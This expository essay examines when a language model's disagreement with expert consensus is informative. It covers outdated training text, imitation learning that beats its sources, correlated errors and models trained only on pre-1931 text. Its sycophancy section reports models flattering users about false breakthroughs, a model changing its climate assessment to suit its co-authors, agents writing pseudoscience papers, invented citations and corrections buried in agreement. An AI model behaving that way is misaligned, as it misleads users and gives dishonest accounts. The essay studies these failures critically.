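Sometimes a model contradicts current experts because it repeats advice that experts have since abandoned. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts until age three. It dropped the advice in 2008, and in 2015 a large trial found that feeding peanuts to high-risk infants cut the rate of peanut allergy by about four fifths. American guidelines now recommend introducing peanuts early for these children. A model with a knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) in 2007 could only have given the old advice.

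A later cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem, because old pages stay in the training text and may outnumber the new ones. If they do, a pure imitator with no cue about the date will usually give the old advice, although no up-to-date paediatrician would. Asking for current guidelines should help, since recent text mostly gives the new advice. Looking up the guidelines avoids the problem.

When a model contradicts experts only because many old pages in its training data contain a view they have since abandoned, its dissent may be even less informative than noise. Experts usually change their minds because better evidence came in, so this dissent is concentrated on questions where they have recently corrected a mistake. Experts do occasionally abandon a correct view and return to it later, but even then the model's dissent doesn't reflect any assessment of the reasons for the change.

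Answer keys also go out of date. *DISCO* notes that the revised TruthfulQA leaves out questions that had become outdated. A model that had learned the newer answer to such a question could have been marked wrong, and so appeared to dissent, even though it agreed with experts at the time.

### Agreeing with the user

In all the cases so far, the model's dissent started with its training text, but it can also start with the person asking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as models' tendency to fit their answers to the user's beliefs, often making those answers less truthful. A model may therefore agree with someone who believes he has refuted relativity, although it would have defended relativity if a student had asked about it.

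Models tell people that they have made important breakthroughs often enough that eggsyntax (2025) wrote a guide for them on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. Typically, the person has no publications in the field and has had a long conversation with a model about a theory, often in physics, mathematics or the study of consciousness. The model may have told them that their doubts show how sound the theory is. Some of the resulting work is wrong in uninteresting ways. In the comments, eggsyntax says that typical errors include adding quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

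The guide's first test is to give the theory to a different model in a new account, with a prompt that asks for a critical analysis and doesn't reveal whose theory it is. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and shouldn't take a critical answer back to the first model, which will probably explain it away. If the theory passes, the next step is to publish a quantitative prediction before running an experiment that could refute it. Eggsyntax also warns against dismissing an idea just because a language model was involved, since models had come up with some novel ideas by 2025.

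Hiding the author's identity helps because a sycophantic model agrees with the user the way Goldman's disciple agrees with his guru. Its agreement adds no evidence to the user's own opinion, even when it comes with equations. A quick test for sycophancy is to present the opposite theory with the same enthusiasm in a separate conversation and see whether the model endorses that too.

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known product of such a collaboration. It lists xAI's model Grok 3 as lead author and concludes that natural causes, not human emissions, dominate climate change. Science Feedback's fact-check *What is peer-review?* notes that the journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission and that the journal's stated aim is to publish work contradicting the UN's climate panel. One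 blog post promoting the paper drew more than a million views.

Grok is hard to see as an independent dissenter, given how the human authors say they wrote the paper. They pointed out that Grok had omitted recent papers by certain researchers, including Willie Soon, one of the co-authors, and Grok then revised its assessment. Cohler and colleagues present the result as Grok's "true belief at this point in time". But Soon and Legates had disputed the consensus for years before Grok existed, and a model that agrees with its users after they have chosen some of its reading gives outsiders no new reason to accept their conclusion.

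The paper's own figures also contradict its central argument. It treats human emissions of about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year as negligible compared with natural flows more than 20 times as large. But those flows go both into and out of the air, and by the paper's figures the oceans and land absorb a net total of about 8 billion tonnes a year. If nature removes more carbon from the air than it adds, it can't be the source of the increase.

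Two tests from 2026 measured how readily models go along with false theories. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI research agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to write a complete research paper supporting each one. The agents almost never refused, and their average times ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper. The highest resistance score was 27.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the scoring marks an agent as less resistant if its paper is well written and well laid out. The agents were also told to support the claims, so their compliance doesn't show that they believed them.

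A follow-up with neutral instructions is more relevant to dissent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially rejected or weakened 48.5% of the claims with the neutral prompt, compared with only 7% with the original one. The remaining 51.5% of the papers still supported pseudoscience, which limits how informative Codex's support could be. Even if it supported every correct theory that experts wrongly reject, it would be only about twice as likely to support one of those as to support one of these absurd claims. Its support would then raise a 1% chance that a theory is true to about 2%.

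The agents kept closest to the original claims in physics, engineering and earth science, and departed from them more often in mathematics and mysticism. *PseudoBench* suggests this is because mathematical claims are easy to check by calculation and mystical ones don't look like science, while bad physical theories use familiar formulas and are hard to refute quickly. If so, models are most likely to support false claims in the subjects where users would find the errors hardest to detect.

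How strongly a model follows the user's lead depends on who made it. Arena, which compares AI models, published results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have helped it a little. Longer reasoning often made the results worse, perhaps because training on problems that always have solutions teaches a model to look for one. Good results on these questions may not carry over to other tasks. Claude models took the top 11 places on BullshitBench, but Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had the lowest resistance score of the seven agents in PseudoBench.

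Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so developers who train on such ratings could make the problem worse. Users who hope for a yes may also miss a correction and think the model agrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that when users state something false, models often bury the correction in affirmative and indirect phrasing.

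### Evidence that nobody put together

From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. The correct number is 46. According to a well-known account, some textbooks of the time printed photographs that clearly showed 46 chromosomes with captions that gave the number as 48, so the experts' publications contained evidence against the consensus.

Expert text contains measurements, tables and case reports as well as conclusions, and the conclusions don't always follow from the evidence. If a model dissented because it detected such a mismatch, its dissent would be an insight based on observations that the experts had recorded but failed to use. The relevant observations might also be scattered across fields whose members don't read each other's work. Dissent with this cause should be much more common where the experts are wrong, because a false belief tends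 to contradict some of the recorded observations.

Imitation training does little to make a model act on such a contradiction. A model trained on those textbooks would have had a lower loss for writing "48", as they did, than "46". Contradictory evidence also turns up when the experts are right. In 2011 physicists working on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable. A model that had concluded from their report that relativity was false would have been wrong, even though it had combined real evidence.

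A reader can distinguish this kind of dissent in practice by looking up the pieces and checking whether the conclusion follows from them. Readers need to look them up because a model can also fabricate the pieces. In PseudoBench, between 3.9% and 18% of each agent's references to outside work appeared to be invented, and Grok's co-authors had to correct numerous citations in the climate paper.

Even a model with real insights may produce mostly worthless dissent if the other causes are common enough. Suppose again that the consensus is wrong on 100 questions out of 10,000. Insight leads a model to dissent on 1% of those 100 and on only 0.01% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 100. But fabrication, myths and sycophancy also make it dissent on 2% of all questions, whether or not the experts are right. The model will then dissent about 202 times, and the experts will be wrong in only 3 of those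 cases, or 1.5%. If users could remove nine tenths of this noise by asking again in a new conversation, hiding their own opinion and looking up the evidence, the share would rise to about 5.5% with no change in the model's insight.

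## Can imitation alone make a model more accurate than its sources?

A model that contradicts experts can only offer much insight if training on people's writing can make it more accurate than those people. Imitation can do this, at least in some settings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the games of weak chess players, and two of the three models played much better than anyone they had learned from. The models did better because the players made different mistakes, which cancelled out. But such mistakes have already cancelled out in an expert consensus, so the same effect gives a model no advantage over it.

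### Averages and votes

Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence when its average score on a task is higher than that of the best individual it imitated. Their mathematical setting favors the model. Several experts answer questions from the same pool, each equally often, and the model is trained on unlimited examples and fits them perfectly.

Even so, the model can't beat the best expert if it answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned. Imitation training fits the average of the experts. If one of two experts answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the other 50%, the model will answer "yes" 70% of the time. This amounts to choosing an expert at random for each question and copying the answer, so the model's expected score is the average of theirs:

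model's score = (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert *k*) ÷ *k*

A model that gives each answer as often as the experts do has an expected score equal to the average of theirs, so it can't be expected to beat the best expert. If three experts get 90%, 70% and 50% of questions right and the model imitates them equally, it gets 70% on average. This is because the expected score is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so mixing the experts' answers mixes their scores in the same proportions.

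Lowering the temperature changes the result because the model then gives the most common answer almost every time. In the following example, three experts each get a different question wrong.

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Model right at temperature 1 | Model right at temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wrong | right | right | 67% | 99.9% |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 67% | 99.9% |
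| 3 | right | right | wrong | 67% | 99.9% |

Each expert gets two questions out of three right, and so does the model on average at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds of the right answer rise from 2:1 to 1,024:1, so the model gets all three right almost every time, which none of the experts could do. Because the most common answer is right on every question, the model doesn't need to find out which expert to trust on which question.

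Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when this vote would beat the best expert, which it often wouldn't. If the experts who score 90%, 70% and 50% answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is better than their average but worse than the best of them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports ample evidence that human crowds beat their average member, but only some evidence that they beat their best.

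The most common answer in the combined text doesn't have to be any expert's usual answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who are each wrong most of the time, but in different ways. Say each gives the right answer 40% of the time and a favourite wrong answer 60% of the time. In the combined text, the right answer has 40% and the two wrong ones 30% each. At a low temperature, the model will give the right answer, contradicting what both experts usually say. A model can also be more accurate than a single careless author if his slips vary from page to page, because it can learn what he writes when he doesn't slip.

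### Chess players who blunder differently

The chess models had 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Zhang and colleagues took human games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion available for the first ten months of 2023. They trained three models, on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

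At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the highest rating in its training data. The standard rating formula predicts that a player with that advantage will score about 95% of the points in a match.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0% across all positions in a sample of games, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game, then lose it with one blunder. If a thousand players reach the same critical position and 300 find the good move while the rest choose among ten bad ones, the good move is still the most common.

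The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its sources. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The stronger players probably share a weakness, such as an inability to see through certain plans. In common positions, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, but this is only weak support for the explanation because variety also falls when players agree on good moves. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* points out that a crowd needs errors that are only weakly correlated, which is not the same as having varied answers.

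An earlier set of chess programs shows the same effect. Researchers trained each version of Maia to predict the moves of human players at a particular level. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that every version plays above the level of its training games, and compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players.

None of this shows a model finding something that chess players couldn't. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. The political scientist Henry Farrell agrees in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, published in Programmable Mutter, and describes the model as a better way of extracting what a group of players already knows. One of his readers asked what happens if the common knowledge is wrong.

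### Specialists who write about their own subject

Chess is an unusual domain because every player faces the same kind of task. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on facts instead. They took a large network of facts from the database Wikidata and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could have already learned the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs about the people and places in the network.

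In the first experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts. For each of the other facts, the expert believed a random falsehood of the right type, such as the wrong country. A model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts name the right country, and the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. The right country is therefore the most common answer, and the model gives it. If the 80 had all named the same wrong country, the model would have named that country too.

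Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, in which case a vote won't help. But a model can still do better than each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made the simulated experts write more about the areas they knew best. Even when each expert was right about only 1% of all the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas.

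Low temperature isn't essential here. The proof that a model can't beat its best source assumed that all experts write equally often about every question, and specialists don't. For two experts, A and B, Abreu and colleagues show that a model answering with the learned probabilities can beat both only if the following condition holds:

average of (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text) > 0

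For a model to be more accurate than the experts it imitates, each expert has to write more where she is more accurate. Take a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 72.5%. If each writes 90% of the text in her own field, a model trained on both will score 90.5% at temperature 1. If they write equally about both fields, it will score 72.5%, no better than either of them. If each writes 90% of the text in the other's field, it will score 54.5%.

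In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) identifies specialisation as one of five ways a model trained by imitation could outperform people. He says such a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who write most may know least, he expects imitation to produce worse answers than the average person would give.

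Because experts specialise, a model can be right to contradict one of them, and sometimes many. Most family doctors have probably never seen a case of a particular rare disease, and if asked, they might share an outdated view of it. But they rarely write about it, while specialists do, so a model that contradicts the family doctors may simply be repeating the specialists. The model would then be right to disagree with most doctors, but it would still agree with the consensus of those qualified to judge.

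### Errors that experts share

When everyone who writes about a question makes the same mistake, a model can't correct it by following the majority or a specialist. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general limit on voting when errors have a common cause. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong falls, but only as far as the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If doctors all learned from a textbook that is wrong about 10% of treatments, and they make no other mistakes, the majority will be wrong about the same 10% no matter how many doctors vote.

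Even a mild correlation makes large crowds much less useful. *Odds Law* gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a correlated group is worth, in terms of how closely its vote clusters around the expected share:

effective number of voters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can limit a majority vote. On multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a given question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote had no way to identify it. The voters were language models, which may have more errors in common than people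 do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found that different models' errors are correlated, and more so for more capable models.

Imitation training might still favour the truth for some reason other than votes, such as a true theory being easier to learn than a false one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers when right and wrong ones are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, the errors for each type of problem followed the same false rule, as if half the writers had learned the same wrong method.

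To measure the models' preference, Krestnikov calculated how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

share = probability of the correct solution ÷ (probability of the correct solution + total probability of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on this set of problems, but on a second set the preference appeared from 12 million parameters. Against the consistent false rules, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and therefore slightly more probable, not to a preference for falsehood. About half of the gap disappeared when he compared only solutions of equal length.

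He also found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters showed no preference against a consistent false rule. When a consistent error was more common than the truth, the models usually preferred the error. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90% of pairs.

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Random errors take more information to store than a simple rule does, so he argued that training would favour whichever set of answers was simpler to describe. He withdraws this explanation in the current version of the paper, because his two main experiments in support of it compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. When a model can't predict which error will appear, it divides its probability among many possible errors, so the correct solution gets more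 probability than any single error even if it has no more than half of the total. On the same problems, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when it was compared with all possible errors, and 77.6% when it was compared with only the error in the training text.

That division is a misleading measure of what a model prefers, but it improves the model's answers for the same reason that the scattered votes helped in Abreu's experiment. The 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most probable next character. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%.

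Krestnikov can't explain one exception. The truth did gain an advantage over a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, scoring 55.6% in the largest model he trained on that rule. His models are also much smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims. But the experiment removes one reason for optimism, because a model trained to predict experts' text learns their consistent mistakes the same way it learns any other pattern.

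### Why a consensus is harder to beat than an expert

An expert consensus is already the majority answer, so lowering a model's sampling temperature makes the model give it more often. If 95% of expert writing on a question gives the consensus answer, a model trained to imitate that writing will give a different answer one time in 20 at temperature 1 and almost never at 0.1. The lower temperature removes the model's errors if the consensus is right, but removes its only correct answers if the consensus is wrong. A low temperature can therefore make a model more accurate than individual experts, but it also makes the model repeat the errors most of them share.

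Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance, two of which are easy to confuse. A model can have a better overall score than the best individual, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. Or it can do better on each question than whichever person is best at that question. A model must do the second to be right when every expert is wrong, and it can achieve transcendence without doing so. In the example with three experts, the model got every question right and no expert did, but two of the three experts agreed with it on each question.

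So imitation can justify a model's disagreement with one expert, who may be making mistakes that other experts don't share or writing outside his field. It gives much less support to disagreement with a consensus, because neither voting nor specialisation makes a model more likely to disagree where a whole field is wrong. Justifying that disagreement requires some other source of information. Cunningham suggests a few, and two of them, patterns in recorded observations and combinations of facts, could in principle come from imitation alone.

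### Predicting Venus

The training text contains observations as well as opinions, and a model might find a pattern in the observations that no human noticed. Cunningham's example is a collection of astronomical records with an unrecognised cycle. Imitation training would reward a model for learning the cycle, because the model would then predict the next entry more accurately. But training would also reward it for repeating the astronomers' mistaken theory wherever the text contains an astronomer's explanation.

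Cunningham concludes that the wording of a prompt could decide whether a user gets the experts' prediction or the model's own. "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" resembles a question to an expert, so the model should answer it with the experts' theory. "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" resembles the start of an observation record, so the model should continue it with whatever it has learned from the observations, which could be more accurate.

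If Cunningham is right, asking a model whether the experts are wrong is a poor way to find out what it has learned, because its answer would repeat their views. A better method would be to collect many of its predictions, compare them with the accepted theory and see which fits new observations. A discrepancy found this way would deserve more attention than the model's answer to a direct question, since it could come from measurements that the experts recorded but didn't understand. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

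An experiment with simulated planets supports the first half of his idea, that a model can predict well without having a usable theory. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems it hadn't seen.

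The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses, and didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law. An astronomer could still have used the first model's predictions.

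Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and calculating a force that depends on distance requires an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences to keep small errors from building up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

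This shows that learning to predict can produce something like a physical law. But the researchers chose the restriction knowing that Newton's laws need only a planet's current and previous positions. They argue that such assumptions are simple and general, and can be made without knowing the law. That may be true, but a language model trained on old astronomical tables would have none of these advantages. It would also receive the positions as tokens, mixed with the theories of the people who recorded them.

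### Combining facts

The other possibility is that a model combines facts that no single expert knows in full. Cunningham has a simple mathematical model of this. In an everyday version, one travel agent knows that a hotel room costs $100, or $90 without breakfast. Another knows that the room costs $100, or $85 without parking. Neither knows the price without both, but anyone who reads both agents' notes can work out that it should be $75, as long as the two discounts can be added together.

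Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could combine facts from different experts. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where somebody was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew its capital. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew, so that it could learn the form of such questions. The model could recall nearly all of the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that no single expert could have answered, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised the model's score to 37%.

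Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Once it has written down the country, some expert could have answered the rest of the question. The main difficulty is making the connection without writing out that step.

Other experiments have found that models have even more trouble combining facts silently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could succeed when one fact was real. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied questions whose linking fact, such as the country in the example above, had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard model trained to predict every token answered almost none of these questions. Abreu's model may have done better partly because some of its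 links had appeared in such examples.

Large commercial models have become better at this. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing any intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show what imitation alone can do.

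Combining facts can give a model grounds to disagree with a consensus because, even if nearly all the experts accept each fact, they haven't collectively judged the conclusion that follows from them. If that conclusion contradicts what the field believes, the model is using some of what the experts know to dispute something else they believe.

Abreu's experiment tested an easier case than correcting a mistaken consensus. Its simulated experts wrote only true statements, and the training text contained no wrong answers to the test questions. The model answered questions the experts had not addressed. When a consensus is wrong, the wrong answer appears throughout the training text, like the 48 human chromosomes reported in old biology textbooks, and a model can lower its loss just by repeating it. Written reasoning gives the model a better chance of reaching the correct answer, because it can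 state the facts first and work from them.

Written reasoning also lets other people check the result, which matters because errors accumulate. If each step in an argument is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, a two-step argument is sound about 90% of the time and a ten-step argument about 60%. A two-step argument from well-established facts might therefore be a good reason to doubt an untested belief, but a ten-step argument against the conservation of energy almost certainly contains a mistake, which readers can look for in the written steps.

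## Could a model trained on the text of its time have rejected that era's consensus?

Researchers can test whether a model could catch a mistake that a whole field shares by using a past mistake that experts have since corrected. They train a model only on text from before the discovery, give it the evidence available at the time, and see whether it reaches the conclusion that contemporaries rejected. Mastroianni's AI in ancient Greece was an imaginary version of this experiment, and people have now built real versions for more recent periods.

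The best-known proposal came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in Nature.

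In a strict version of this Einstein test, a committee would choose a breakthrough and collect everything people knew before it. The testers would then describe the unsolved problems of the day without highlighting clues that only hindsight shows to be important. If the model asked for an experiment that was feasible at the time, they would give it the result. To pass, the model would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

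To test this, a model has to learn from old text from the start. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 isn't enough. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

### Models that stop in 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to the model phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. Hla's model once answered that light breaks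 up into many independent pulses. But Hla reports that it usually failed, and that it mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

The model's answer about pulses may have been repeating an old heresy, as a Greek model might have repeated Anaxagoras. Newton had also thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, usually to explain why it was wrong. Einstein added that the energy of each packet is proportional to the frequency of the light, which explains why faint violet light can release electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. An answer that mentions pulses without this relation doesn't explain the effect.

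Talkie is a larger model with a later cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing such models on inventions that came after the cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

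Their most interesting result so far is more modest. After being given a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, models trained on pre-1931 text wrote some correct new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Talkie's sources could not have contained that program, since Python didn't exist in 1930. But Talkie was extending a pattern in the prompt, which is much easier than rejecting a theory that runs through the whole training text.

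Several other models have cutoffs near the date Hassabis proposed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff, and Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Even 1913 is slightly too late for the test, because Einstein published a draft of general relativity that year.

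### Why a failure says little

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) developed TypewriterLM and compared it with other historical models, including Hla's, which they call GPT-1900. They described historical events and asked each model to give the year and explain what had happened. They also gave the models difficult school science questions.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff recalled correctly | Difficult school science questions |
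| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | 51.6% |

The science questions are multiple-choice, nearly always with four options, so Hla's model did no better than guessing. The science scores are from before the models were tuned to follow instructions. The questions' modern wording may partly explain the low score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, the score of Hla's model rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. Even so, nobody should expect a model at this level to discover quantum mechanics, any more than they would expect it of a ten-year-old, so its failure is weak evidence about what imitation can do.

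The shortage of good text will be hard to overcome. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about a fortieth of the ten trillion that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. All of the old text also had to be transcribed from paper. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

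Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would provide a much better test, but it would still be far less capable than a 2026 model, and nobody can write more text from 1911. So people who think that imitation is enough will probably always be able to blame a failure on the lack of data.

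### Why a success might not say much either

If a historical model produced relativity, people would first suspect that its training data included descriptions of the theory. Levine and colleagues used software to remove documents with signs of later origin, but Talkie can still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. It can also give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

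Later knowledge gets into the training data because new text is added to old documents. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. Luo and colleagues traced some of their leaks to journals catalogued under the year the series began. TypewriterLM could produce text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a later volume of an old series had passed the filter.

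Such leaks are rare. In Luo and colleagues' test, no model's output reflected more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even under lenient scoring. But a single leak might be enough for a model to pass the Einstein test. If 0.001% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens of training text were written after 1913, that would be 540,000 tokens, or about five books, and one of them could be an introduction to relativity.

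Showing that a model is free of text from after its cutoff is also hard. One common check measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of historical events, which should fall after the cutoff. Talkie does assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which applies the same idea to a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, finds a similar fall in other models of older text, including one trained on a collection that contains the test material. Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. When someone asked Talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", even though its training text had clearly included some information about the war.

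Training a historical model to hold a conversation is another way modern material can leak into it. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to converse with it, and acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by building their training answers from words in pre-1913 passages.

The prompt can also supply some of the insight. Hla gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which Einstein used to argue that acceleration and gravity feel the same. Arriving at that idea was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Even a prompt that only describes the photoelectric effect points the model to one of the many puzzles of 1900 that would turn out to matter. And if someone who knows the right theory picks the most promising of hundreds of answers, some of the insight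 comes from that person.

The choice of test cases can mislead in the same way. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the laws were right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he again proposed an unseen planet, called Vulcan. That planet didn't exist, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. A model that rejected Newton's laws whenever a planet strayed would have been right about Mercury and wrong about Uranus, but the Einstein test would show only its success with Mercury.

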